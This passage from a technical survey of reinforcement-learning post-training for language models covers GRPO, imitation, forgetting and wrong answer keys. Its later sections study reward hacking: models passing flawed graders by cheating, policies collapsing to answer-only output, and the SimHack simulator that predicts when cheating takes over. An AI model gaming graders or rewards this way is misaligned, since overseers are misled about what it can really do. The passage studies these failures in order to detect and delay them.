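The experiments ran GRPO and imitation twice each, then GRPO a third time. The scores below are for the 7-billion-parameter model. In Where2Place, the model must point to a suitable spot in an image. VSI-Bench tests spatial judgements about videos, Cosmos covers physical reasoning, and EgoSchema uses long videos.

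| After | Where2Place, direct answer | Where2Place, reasoning first | VSI-Bench, reasoning first | Cosmos, reasoning first | EgoSchema, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.0 | 11.6 | 30.3 | 51.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO, round 1 | 32.2 | 44.5 | 35.0 | 40.3 | 61.4 |
| Imitation, round 1 | 38.6 | 35.4 | 40.2 | 49.5 | 70.0 |
| GRPO, round 2 | 43.4 | 41.2 | 42.6 | 52.0 | 70.6 |
| Imitation, round 2 | 49.5 | 54.0 | 45.3 | 52.6 | 65.6 |
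| GRPO, round 3 | 53.5 | 59.0 | 52.4 | 51.1 | 68.8 |
| Only GRPO | – | 36.0 | 44.9 | 51.5 | 67.4 |
| Only imitation | – | 25.4 | 40.7 | 51.0 | 59.2 |

Direct answers on Where2Place improved in every phase. When the model reasoned before answering, its score fell nine points on Where2Place in the first round of imitation, five on EgoSchema in the second, and almost eleven on Cosmos in the first GRPO phase. The full method finished well above GRPO alone on Where2Place and VSI-Bench and about level with it on EgoSchema and Cosmos. Some of these changes must come from noise or differences in data, since DPPO scored 8.5 points higher on Where2Place after its first GRPO phase than the GRPO-only run did when complete.

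In a second comparison, which gave each method the same amount of data, the untrained model averaged 33.5% across five benchmarks, GRPO alone and imitation alone each averaged about 40%, and DPPO averaged 51.0%. Alternating between the two therefore very probably helped, but the size of the gain depends on the evaluation. On RefSpatial, a test of locating objects and places, the model improved from 7.4 to 28.2 in this comparison but from 16.7 to 22.3 in the paper's main results table.

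The headline result is a 20.3% relative improvement for the 72-billion-parameter model, whose average over twelve benchmarks rose 10.8 points, from 53.0 to 63.8. Five of the twelve (PhyX, VSI-Bench, Where2Place, RefSpatial and Cosmos) share their names with datasets that the paper lists as examples of its training data. **Those five gained 21 points on average, and the other seven gained about three.** Test questions may have leaked into training. A dataset can have separate training and test parts, but the paper doesn't describe such a separation. The *Pelican-VL 1.0* report also says that success rates on benchmarks helped to schedule the training phases. The three-point average gain is therefore the safer guide to how far the improvement generalises.

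Zhang and colleagues also trained a model on randomly sampled questions, without the filter in step 2. After one round, this model scored about three points below DPPO on two benchmarks and one point above it on a third. In the second GRPO phase it collapsed, giving only final answers with no reasoning. They blame reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward without doing the task properly. One collapsed run is weak evidence that the filter prevents such a collapse. They did not try replacing the weak set with an equal number of random questions, which would have tested whether it matters that the demonstrations target failures.

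### Does it matter which questions get demonstrations?

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran that test on maths problems in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with either GRPO or imitation and tracked its results on 1,000 validation questions. GRPO did better on questions the model had solved in at least three of eight attempts. Imitation did better on those it had never solved, but it also made the model fail some questions it used to get right.

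Their method, ReLIFT, therefore uses imitation only on questions that the policy gets wrong in all eight attempts. It looks up a solution by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, checks its final answer against the answer key and stores the solution in a buffer. Once the buffer holds a full batch, the policy takes one imitation step and returns to GRPO.

| Training | Average over six tests | Demonstrations | GPU-hours |
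|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.9% | 0 | 320 |
| Imitation | 49.0% | 46,000 | 64 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 50.8% | about 8,600 | 508 |
| ReLIFT | 52.6% | about 8,600 | 416 |

ReLIFT scored 1.8 points higher than imitation followed by GRPO, the fairest comparison because it used the same number of demonstrations. Nearly half of that lead came from MMLU-Pro, the only test outside maths. When Ma and colleagues kept the same schedule but filled the buffer with questions the policy could sometimes solve, accuracy was lower and answers were longer. Training collapsed when they took an imitation step after every GRPO step. These results support the rule that demonstrations help most on questions the policy always fails, and that too many demonstrations interfere with what the policy learns by trial.

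### Expert routes for a navigation agent

Vision-and-language navigation uses the same idea in a setting where demonstrations are easy to obtain. An agent receives an instruction such as to walk through an archway and turn right, and has to find its way through a photographed building. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation*, first train the agent by imitation, then with GRPO on eight trajectories (complete walks) per instruction. An instruction counts as a hard case if none of the eight ends within a set distance of the goal. When 200 hard cases have accumulated, the agent trains on the expert routes for all of them, using the loss

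L = −(1/|B|) × Σ_i Σ_t log π(a*_t | s*_t, W_i)

where B is the buffer of hard cases, W_i is an instruction, and a*_t is the expert's action in situation s*_t. Li and colleagues then empty the buffer.

Unlike right-or-wrong maths rewards, these rewards can differ even when every attempt fails, because walks longer than the shortest route lose points. If the shortest route is 10 metres, failed walks of 12 and 20 metres score −0.05 and −0.25, so GRPO reinforces the shorter walk even though it is also wrong. A separate weight gives more credit to steps that approach the goal, but length still determines how the walks rank. An expert route, by contrast, shows the agent where it should have gone.

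The ablation uses instructions in buildings the agent has never seen. SPL is the success rate with a penalty for detours, and the scores average three seeds.

| Training | Success rate | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 79.40% | 69.97% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 81.25% | 72.08% |
| The same with replay, buffer of 100 | 81.64% | 72.41% |
| The same with replay, buffer of 200 | 81.88% | 72.65% |
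| The same with replay, buffer of 400 | 81.77% | 72.53% |

Replay added 0.63 points to the success rate, a quarter of the total gain over imitation. The paper doesn't report variation between seeds, so chance could explain a gain of this size, though all three buffer sizes did better than no replay. Increasing attempts per instruction from eight to 16 added only 0.08 points and doubled training time and memory use. Li and colleagues describe replay as a way to stabilise training rather than a core component, which fits these results.

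### Where the demonstrations come from

In navigation, the map of the building supplies a correct route for every instruction. For most other tasks, someone has to write the solutions, and the questions that need them are the ones the policy finds hardest. DPPO's teacher may not be strong enough to write these solutions. The 38-billion-parameter version of InternVL 3.5, which helps to check DPPO's data, averaged 53.9 on the twelve benchmarks. The 72-billion-parameter policy averaged 53.0 before training and 63.8 after. A teacher with a lower average can still be better at particular skills, but it will help less with each round. Human-written demonstrations would avoid this limit. Ma and colleagues consider them feasible because ReLIFT needs so few, but did not test them.

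Imitation can also change the policy's style while teaching it the missing method, because a demonstration is text that the policy would rarely write itself. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, answers averaged about 2,200 tokens after GRPO, 3,500 after ReLIFT and 5,500 after imitation alone, because the policy was copying DeepSeek-R1's long solutions.

*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) tries to avoid using outside solutions. When every attempt fails, a copy of the model receives information about what went wrong and acts as the teacher. In one group of eight attempts at a programming task, four used up their 8,192 tokens without ever running code, and a fifth ran out after one failed run. The other three ran code until they reached the turn limit, but their algorithm was wrong. All eight get a reward of zero, although the first four needed to start testing sooner and the last three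 needed a different algorithm.

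## Losing problems the model had already solved: ReMind

Deliberate practice and ReLIFT deal with questions that the policy always fails. The policy can also lose the ability to solve questions that it previously always solved while it trains on something else.

Suppose a policy passes all eight attempts at a fractions question, which makes a zero-variance group. The other questions in the batch still change the parameters, and the policy uses those same parameters for fractions. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, approximate the effect of one step on the pass rate p of question x as

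p_{t+1}(x) ≈ p_t(x) − α ∇p_t(x) · g_t

where g_t is the gradient of the batch's loss and α is the learning rate. The pass rate falls when the step that helps the batch points away from the direction that would raise p(x).

GRPO can correct such a slip only if the trainer draws the question again and at least one attempt fails. If the pass rate has dropped to 0.9, all eight attempts still succeed 43% of the time. A sampler that avoids easy questions may never draw the question again, in which case its records will still show eight passes out of eight.

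If the pass rate falls to zero, GRPO has no successes to reinforce. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on addition puzzles in which letters stand for digits. Learning largely stopped within 150 steps, as the share of questions with both correct and incorrect answers in their group fell to zero. The final policy solved 31.8% of the test puzzles whether it had one attempt or 64, so more sampling would not have helped.

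### Telling forgetting from luck

A simple way to look for forgetting is to save the model at intervals and count the questions that some earlier version solved and the last one didn't. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* with eight checkpoints of Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO. The final model solved 73.8% of MATH-500, but at least one checkpoint solved 89.6%. On GPQA-Diamond the gap was 41 points. Some of that gap is luck, because the test has four choices per question, and a model that guessed at random at all eight checkpoints would be right at least once on 90% of the questions.

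Luck also complicates the evidence from *MCPO*, which retested mastered questions (16 passes in 16 attempts) one update later and found an average pass rate of about 95%. If all pass rates were equally likely beforehand, such a question would have an expected pass rate of 17/18, or about 94%, even if the policy hadn't changed. Real pools hold more questions with pass rates near 1, so luck probably explains only part of the drop from 100%.

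Shen and colleagues use a more careful measure. For each question they compare the current pass rate with the best one so far, and call the average shortfall the *unrecovered loss*. The average rise from the starting pass rate to the best one is the *attained gain*, so

change in accuracy = attained gain − unrecovered loss

The best of several noisy measurements is usually too high. If a model's pass rate on a question stays at 0.5 and is measured with eight attempts at each of ten checkpoints, the best score will be about 0.76 on average, and the model will seem to have lost 26 points. Shen and colleagues therefore split the answers into two halves, using one to choose the best checkpoint and the other to score it. This tends to understate forgetting.

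Forgetting is still large by this measure. Qwen3-8B-Base improved from 23.7% to 34.4% on held-out maths problems, a net change of 10.7 points from a 28.2-point gain and a 17.5-point loss. In six other pairings of model and task, the loss was between 5.7 and 9.6 points. On the letter puzzles it was only 0.2 points, because the starting model had rarely solved them.

### Correct-set turnover

Qin and colleagues call this two-way traffic *correct-set turnover*. The policy acquires some questions while it loses others, and average accuracy shows only the difference. They count a question as mastered if all its rollouts pass, and write M_t for the set of mastered questions at step t. Then

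retention = |M_t ∩ M_{t+Δ}| / |M_t|

is the share of them that the policy still masters Δ steps later.

The main experiment in ReMind trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on 123,000 difficult questions about images. Validation accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps of GRPO, while the number of questions that the model had once solved but now got wrong kept rising. By the end, the model was getting about 190 of the roughly 500 validation questions it had solved at some point wrong.

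A separate test with 64 attempts at each of 700 validation questions is less affected by chance. GRPO raised the average pass rate from 26.9% to 48.6%, but 13% of the questions ended below their starting pass rate. Losses were most common among questions the starting model solved less than 10% of the time, where 24% got worse. The 87 questions it solved more than 90% of the time barely changed, from 98.1% to 97.8% on average. So the skills most easily lost are mostly ones the model had only just begun to show, and questions that were easy from the start need little protection.

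### How ReMind schedules reviews

Qin and colleagues' remedy, *ReMind*, puts mastered questions back into training at intervals:

1. After the verifier scores a batch, each question that passed all eight attempts joins a queue with a probability of 25%. The queue stores only the question's identifier.
2. On every fifth step, the trainer fills up to 10% of the batch from the front of the queue and the rest with questions from the ordinary sampler. It does this before generating any answers, so the number of rollouts stays the same.
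3. The current policy makes eight fresh attempts at every question, and GRPO updates the policy as usual.
4. A reviewed question that passes all eight attempts leaves the queue. If any attempt fails, the question goes to the back to wait for another review.

Here is the schedule for a batch of 20 questions, which leaves two review slots on every fifth step. For simplicity, every mastered question in the example joins the queue.

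| Step | Reviewed | Ordinary questions | What happens | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | none | 20 per step | A, B and C pass 8 of 8 | A, B, C |
| 5 | A, B | 18 | A passes 8 of 8, B passes 6 | C, B |
| 6–9 | none | 20 per step | D passes 8 of 8 | C, B, D |
| 10 | C, B | 18 | Both pass 8 of 8 | D |

Every step generates 160 rollouts. At step 5, A's group is only a check, while B's group also trains the policy.

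In the real runs, each batch held 256 questions, so about 2% of slots (25 in every 1,280) went to review. Reviews added 0.3 hours to a 12.7-hour run.

### Is an early review cheaper?

Qin and colleagues argue that a trainer should review a question soon after the policy masters it, because forgetting is much harder to repair later. They took questions that a policy had solved in all 16 attempts and either kept them in training or withheld them for 20 steps. The policy still solved 85% to 91% of the questions in all 16 attempts when they stayed in training, compared with 78% to 84% when they were withheld. The lower rate had not fully recovered ten steps after the withheld questions returned.

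The all-or-nothing criterion may exaggerate this gap. A model that solves a question 99% of the time still fails at least one of 16 attempts 15% of the time. If all questions within a condition had the same pass rate, the rates for the two conditions would be about 99.2% and 98.7%. The gap could also come from a few questions whose pass rates fell sharply.

ReMind's estimate of how much training a repair takes is weaker still, because it divides a drop in probability by a number of training steps, and that ratio has no clear meaning. Under GRPO, waiting also doesn't necessarily make a moderate slip harder to repair, since a question with a pass rate of 0.5 produces more reward variance than one at 0.95 and so gets a stronger correction per visit. Waiting is most dangerous when the pass rate might fall close to zero.

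ReMind's reviews aren't especially early either. Questions that left the queue had spent a median of 71 steps in it, more than three times the delay in the experiment, because questions entered the queue faster than 25 reviews every five steps could clear them. If early review matters as much as Qin and colleagues believe, a shorter queue should help.

### What ReMind gained

The scores below are averages over eight image benchmarks. The two random-review rows use the same 2% of training questions as ReMind but not its queue.

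| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 57.88 |
| GRPO | 60.25 |
| GRPO, review of random earlier questions | 62.92 |
| GRPO, review of random mastered questions | 62.40 |
| GRPO with ReMind | 64.06 |
| DAPO | 61.02 |
| DAPO with ReMind | 64.46 |

ReMind raised GRPO's score by 3.8 points, and more than half of that gain came from two maths benchmarks, WeMath and MathVision. Three methods that train on stored answers scored between 61.2 and 62.0. Validation accuracy was 49.7% after a second epoch of GRPO, compared with 53.9% after one epoch with ReMind.

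Reviewing random earlier questions, whether or not the model had mastered them, achieved 70% of ReMind's gain, so tracking which questions had regressed added only about one point. The 2.7-point gain from replacing one question in fifty with a random old one is surprisingly large, and an unlucky GRPO run could be part of the reason. Qin and colleagues repeated the ReMind run with three more seeds, which averaged 64.18, but they report only one GRPO run. The three seeds' averages had a standard deviation of just 0.03. Judging by the spreads on the individual benchmarks, about 0.2 would be more typical.

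They also varied how often the reviews took place and how much of the batch they filled.

| Review slots | Interval | Share of all training questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the batch | 5 steps | 1% | 62.98 |
| 10% | 5 steps | 2% | 64.06 |
| 20% | 5 steps | 4% | 63.19 |
| 2% | every step | 2% | 63.70 |
| 10% | every step | 10% | 62.83 |

At the same 2% budget, reviewing every step scored 0.36 points lower than reviewing every fifth step, a difference within the noise. Qin and colleagues tried no interval longer than five steps. Spending 10% of all training on review lowered the score by more than a point relative to the default, probably because it displaced questions the policy had yet to learn. A stricter definition of mastery, 16 passes in 16 attempts, raised the average to 64.66, while accepting six passes in eight lowered it to 63.57.

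ReMind didn't seem to slow learning. The GRPO and ReMind policies each solved about 500 validation questions at some point, but by the end GRPO got about 190 of them wrong and ReMind about 155. The starting model had solved 292 questions at least once but no more than half the time. After training, GRPO failed all 64 attempts on 32 of these, and ReMind on 20.

Reviews do not eliminate forgetting. Of the questions that had left the queue by step 200, ReMind's policy later failed at least one of 16 attempts on 11.5%. The plain GRPO policy did so on 15.3% of the same questions, but the comparison is biased because these were questions that ReMind's own policy had mastered.

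Shen and colleagues instead store successful answers and add a small imitation term that keeps them probable, favouring questions with low recorded pass rates. On Qwen3-8B-Base, this cut the unrecovered loss from 17.5 points to 4.5. The attained gain also fell, from 28.2 points to 22.1, but final accuracy rose from 34.4% to 41.3%. Stored answers can help even after the policy stops solving a question, whereas sampling the question again at a pass rate of zero produces another group with no correct answers.

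### Does targeting make forgetting worse?

Qin and colleagues measured forgetting over time only for ordinary GRPO sampling, with and without ReMind. Their pool was hard, since a smaller model had failed every question in it four times, but GRPO drew from it without regard to the current pass rate. They also added ReMind to DAPO and to VCRL, a curriculum that prefers questions with varied rewards, and compared final accuracy. None of this shows whether a sampler that targets hard or medium questions forgets more than uniform sampling does. **That link is an inference from the mechanism.**

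The risk of losing solved problems should depend on how a sampler gets its scores. LILO makes new attempts at every candidate, so it can detect when the success rate on a question it once skipped as too easy has fallen to 0.5. The science curriculum that replaces mastered questions never retests them. DARE's Beta rule gives easy questions some chance of selection, though a tiny one at the paper's setting. Fatemi's sampler occasionally retests solved questions, much as ReMind does.

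There are also reasons to doubt that targeting adds much forgetting. In a run that visits each question once, uniform sampling never revisits mastered questions either. When it does revisit them, groups whose answers are all correct contribute nothing to the GRPO update. Shen and colleagues tested whether leaving out these groups explains forgetting. They collected successful answers from GRPO runs and trained new copies of the starting model to imitate them, either in their original order or shuffled. On coding problems, a Llama model lost 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled one. Adding the answers from all-correct groups hardly changed the losses (12.5 and 4.1). The order of the training data therefore seems to matter more than the absence of mastered questions from the update.

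*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that learning some problems harms performance on others. Its remedy still concentrates training on problems the model is unlikely to solve, but adds a penalty that keeps the policy close to the starting model. The paper reports that this increased the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts. Koyluoglu's comparison is the most direct. The Thompson-sampled curriculum lost 27.9 of 500 problems per run and uniform sampling lost 26.2, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

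## Wrong answer keys, exploitable graders and narrow repairs

A sampler can miss a real weakness such as forgetting, and someone reading a rollout log can also see weaknesses or progress that do not exist. A question may look hard only because its answer key is wrong, and a task may look learnable because the policy can pass it by cheating. A repair may look successful because it was tested on the same cases that revealed the problem.

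### Two kinds of wrong key

Suppose a question asks for the sum of the first ten odd numbers, which is 100. If a typo makes the answer key 1000, the policy will never match it, so every group has zero variance and only the rollouts are wasted. If the key is 110, the sum of the first ten even numbers, the policy may add the even numbers by mistake and match the key on two attempts in eight. Those two wrong answers then get an advantage of +1.62 each and the six correct ones get −0.54, so the update reinforces the mistake.

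Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a key like 1000 *inactive* and a key like 110 *active*. Formally, a wrong key is inactive if the policy has zero probability of producing it, and active otherwise. A language model gives almost any string a tiny nonzero probability, so in practice whether a key counts as inactive depends on the number of attempts. A wrong answer that the policy gives once in a thousand attempts appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts.

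Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths questions and corrupted between 10% and 90% of the answer keys. They replaced the correct answer with either a string the model was unlikely to write (an inactive key) or a wrong answer the model had just given (an active key). The scores below are averages over six maths tests and over three tests of science and general reasoning. The untrained model averaged 24.8% on the maths tests and 27.7% on the others.

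| Wrong keys | Maths, inactive | Maths, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% | 58.0% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% | 57.2% | 49.1% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% | 54.7% | 46.7% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% | 51.8% | 25.8% |

Active keys did more damage at every level, and at 90% they left the model worse than before training. Between 30% and 70%, the difference was under two points on maths and five to eight points on the other subjects. The maths difference could be noise, since the table has one score per setting.

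### What a medium-difficulty filter lets through

When a key is wrong, the measured pass rate is the share of attempts that reach the key's wrong answer. For an inactive key this rate is zero, so a medium-difficulty filter like SwS's drops the question. An active key can produce any pass rate. If the policy makes the key's error on half its attempts, the rate is 0.5 and the question gets the top score from LILO, DARE and the Thompson-sampled curriculum.

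A filter can therefore lower the share of wrong keys and still raise the share of harmful ones. Suppose a pool of 10,000 questions has 1,000 wrong keys, 700 inactive and 300 active. If 30% of the correctly labelled questions, half of those with active wrong keys and none of those with inactive ones have a measured pass rate in the medium band, the filter keeps 2,700 correctly labelled questions and 150 with active wrong keys. Wrong keys fall from 10% of the pool to 5.3% of the selection, but active wrong keys rise from 3% to 5.3%. The numbers are invented and the effect is inferred from how the filter works, so its size in real pools is unknown.

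Methods that look for persistent failure have the opposite problem, because questions with inactive wrong keys collect among those the policy always fails. The Kimi rule gives these questions its highest weight. ReLIFT is partly protected because it checks each demonstration against the key, and a correct demonstration will not match a wrong key. Questions with active wrong keys can also become persistent failures. As the policy learns the right method from other questions, it makes the slip that matches the wrong key less often, so its measured pass rate on the mislabelled question falls. SwS's rule, which looks for low and falling pass rates, would then flag the question as a weakness just as the policy learned to solve it correctly.

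A log that stores final answers as well as scores can help separate these cases. Yang and colleagues track the policy's most common answer to each question. They replace the key with that answer if its share of attempts is rising by more than 0.05 per epoch and it has ranked first most often so far. If the policy answers 100 to the odd-numbers question in three, four, five, six and then seven of eight attempts over successive epochs, the share rises by 0.125 per epoch and 100 replaces 110 as the key. Relabelling starts only after about five epochs, so it can't help a run that visits each question once.

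Relabelling raised maths test scores by an average of 3.6 points with inactive keys and 3.9 with active ones. With half the keys active and wrong, more than 90% of the answers chosen by relabelling were correct. The gains were uneven (1.7 points at 30% active keys, 6.4 at 50%), which again suggests considerable noise between runs.

The method depends on the policy usually being right when it is consistent. Their theorem assumes that the correct answer starts out more probable than the wrong key, and that learning on sound questions carries over to mislabelled ones. Under those assumptions, correct answers gain ground on average as long as the share of wrong keys stays below

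ρ_c = γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

where G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on sound and mislabelled questions, and γ measures the carry-over. If G_c and G_n are equal and γ is 0.5, the limit is one third. On a question that the policy consistently misunderstands, the same procedure could replace a correct key with the policy's own error.

### How much damage wrong keys do

Studies from 2026 disagree about whether models can learn from wrong answer keys. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined a dataset that earlier researchers had used to argue that models can learn even when every key is wrong. Its keys were supposedly wrong answers generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Using GPT-5 Pro and manual checks, Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of these answers were correct, and removed the correct ones.

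They then trained the same model on the 12,769 problems that remained. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct keys, 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the requested format. The drop in score grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

These keys were the model's own mistakes, so most of them were probably active. The average training reward was 149% higher than with correct keys because the policy easily reproduced errors it already tended to make. The run with the higher training reward was the worse of the two.

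Zhu and Kang also tested five modified algorithms with half of the keys wrong. Two of them, including DAPO, discard zero-variance groups. None gained more than two points over plain GRPO on all benchmarks, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct keys. This fits the prediction that discarding zero-variance groups can't remove active wrong keys, although the two algorithms that do so also change other parts of training.

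Their second experiment used real annotation errors. They checked 600 training examples by hand from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored between 5.7 and 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, reached a milder conclusion. They filtered questions by difficulty, as difficulty-aware sampling does, keeping only those the model had solved between one and 15 times in 16. They then replaced some keys with the model's most common wrong answer, so all the corrupted keys were active. With up to 30% wrong keys, accuracy stayed close to the result with uncorrupted keys in most of seven pairings of model and subject.

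Beyond that level, the results depended on the model and the subject. Qwen models kept their gains on maths and science with up to 70% of the keys wrong, while Llama models on those subjects, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, got worse once 50% were wrong. On maths, Llama's training reward was almost the same however many keys were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising answers. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, and found that more maths pretraining together with fine-tuning on worked reasoning made a Llama model much more tolerant of wrong keys.

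*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) finds that noisy rewards mainly slow learning down if they still carry some information.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a small loss. Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys, and a loss of that size would still look "close" to clean training in Rahman and colleagues' results. Keeping a gain over the untrained model is also a weaker standard than matching a model trained on correct keys. In BIRD, 62% of the examples were wrong, twice the level that Rahman and colleagues found harmless. A few percent of wrong keys probably lowers the score of a model with strong pretraining in the subject by a point or two, a small loss but as large as most of the gains reported for samplers.

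### Verifiers that err in a pattern

A verifier can also misjudge answers when the key is right. Suppose it accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, at random. Then a question with a true pass rate p has a measured pass rate of

f + (t − f) × p

With t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, a question that the policy never solves has a measured solve rate of 0.2, and one that it always solves has a measured solve rate of 0.8. Both get a LILO score of 0.16, almost two thirds of the maximum, although the policy has no correct attempts to learn from on the first and nothing more to learn from the second. Random errors therefore make questions look closer to medium difficulty than they are, so difficulty estimates become less useful. They distort the direction of the update less, because correct answers still earn more on average as long as t is greater than f.

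Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested verifier errors that follow a pattern, as those of real code checkers and judge models often do. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on sums of decimal numbers with known answers, and built specific faults into the verifier. With a perfect verifier, the share of correct answers rose from about 0.2 to 0.9.

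Rejecting correct answers only delayed learning, whether the rejections were random or systematic. Even a verifier that rejected every answer written in English had this effect, because the policy first learned to avoid the rejections and then improved. Systematically accepting wrong answers was much worse. When the verifier accepted near misses, almost every rollout passed by about step 50, rewards no longer varied within groups, and accuracy stopped rising well below the clean result. Other patterns of false acceptance made accuracy fall to nearly zero.

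The verifier's initial error rate did not predict which of these would happen. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near misses, so that the verifier accepted them on only one side of the true answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the final results were worse, especially for OLMo. A one-sided tolerance seems to push the policy towards consistent over- or underestimates. In their tests of other patterns, the outcome depended mainly on how often the policy already showed the rewarded behaviour and on whether that behaviour tended to occur with correct answers.

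When Egashira and colleagues used a correct verifier on every tenth step, the plateaus mostly became delays, but preventing a collapse required one on every second step. The task was simple arithmetic and the faults were artificial, so the results show what can happen but not how often it does. They also bear on Zhu and Kang's finding, because a wrong key copied from the model's own mistakes is a patterned error that the policy already tends to match.

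### How cheating resembles learning

Reward hacking also distorts measured difficulty. If the policy solves a task with probability s and passes by cheating with probability c, the measured pass rate is s + c. Any sampler that targets medium difficulty would give high priority to a task with s = 0 and c = 0.5, and all the reward from that task would reinforce cheating.

The log of such a task can look as if the model gradually learned to solve it. At first one attempt in a hundred passes, and the question seems too hard. As the model cheats more often, the question enters the medium band and the sampler draws it more frequently. Finally nearly every attempt passes, and the sampler retires the question as mastered. This sequence is inferred from the pass-rate formula, since the experiments below did not use pass-rate samplers.

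GRPO gives a large advantage to the only rewarded response in a group, whether it solves the problem or exploits the grader. That advantage is 3.75 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64. Larger groups are also more likely to contain a rare exploit. For example, if the policy exploits the grader once in 200 attempts, the chance of at least one exploit is 8% in a group of 16 and 27% in a group of 64. So giving hard questions extra attempts, as DARE does, can help the policy find either a solution or an exploit.

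### Predicting when cheating takes over: SimHack

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict the *onset* of cheating before a training run starts. They define the onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts cheat. Their data come from 325 GRPO runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with deliberately flawed grading. A separate, stricter set of tests identified the cheating rollouts.

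The starting rate of cheating was a poor predictor of when the onset would come. A policy that cheated more at first could take much longer to reach it than one that cheated less. The order of the questions, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per question all changed the timing, which also differed between repeated runs of the same recipe.

SimHack replaces the language model with a small simulator:

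1. For each training question, it stores the probabilities that a rollout is correct, a cheat or something else. Rollouts from the untrained policy supply the starting values.
2. It takes the questions that the planned curriculum would use at the next step and draws imaginary rollouts from those probabilities.
3. It updates the probabilities for all the questions, including those outside the batch, and returns to step 2.

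In simplified form, the update is

S_{t+1} ∝ α(B_t) × S_t + β(B_t)

where S_t is the table of probabilities and B_t the batch of simulated outcomes. The factor α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and β lets cheating on one question create a tendency to cheat on others. SimHack learns both from a few real runs. Simulating the same recipe 100 times then gives a range of likely onsets.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the median onset of cheating for eight unseen recipes on the larger one. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of each recipe were off by 23.5%, which shows how much the onset varies by chance. Both methods had zero error on one recipe, probably because cheating never took over before the run ended. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

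They also used the simulator to screen curricula. They simulated a set of hand-designed orderings of the same questions, then ran real training with the four that looked safest. The onset came 96.6% later on average than with four baseline orderings. The share of correct, honest solutions before the onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms.

The 96.6% figure means that these runs trained for almost twice as long before cheating dominated. The orders delay cheating but do not fix the grader. The baselines were a random order, an easy-first order and two orders based on how often the untrained policy cheated on each question. The average therefore includes some poor choices, and the gain over the best baseline must be smaller. The predictions also cover only cheating that a detector can recognise, on questions from the pool used for fitting.

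The easy-first order reached the onset earlier than many alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that it leaves the hard questions for late in training, when few honest solutions compete with the cheats. This is a problem for staged curricula like the one for GSM8K, which deliberately move towards questions that the policy seldom solves. It may not matter when the answer check is reliable, as on GSM8K, but the later stages would need closer monitoring if the tests were incomplete.

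Screening takes less compute than running every candidate, but the savings depend on how many recipes a team compares. The ten small reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three average runs of the larger model. Deng and colleagues also measured the starting probabilities with 1,024 attempts at each of 992 problems, or about a million rollouts. That is as many as 17 average training runs generate, but the measurement can be reused for every recipe that starts from the same policy.

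### Why a test made of failures overstates a repair

Retesting a model only on the questions it failed before a repair overstates the repair's effect. In the *MagicBeanStalk* experiment, an untrained model solved some of its earlier failures just by trying again, an effect known as *regression to the mean*.

Suppose a policy answers 1,000 audit questions once each. Its true pass rate is 0.9 on half of them and 0.4 on the other half. Training then raises the pass rate on the harder half to 0.5.

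| Questions | Failed in the audit | Right on a second try, no training | Right after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 with a true pass rate of 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| 500 with a true pass rate of 0.4 | 300 | 120 | 150 |
| Total | 350 | 165 (47%) | 195 (56%) |

The policy's audit accuracy on the 350 failed questions was 0% by definition. Accuracy on them then rose by 56 points, but 47 of those points would have appeared without any training, so training added nine. On the full set of 1,000 questions, accuracy rose from 65% to 70%.

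Fresh attempts by the untrained policy, the control used for *MagicBeanStalk*, remove this error, and requiring more failures before calling a question a weakness reduces it. Neither step helps if the training data included the failed questions, because the policy may remember the answers. In that case, the evaluation needs new cases that test the same skill. The new cases also need some variety. DPE gained less on charts without new pictures, though the difference was within noise.

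### Robots retrained on shared failures: VLA-GAUGE

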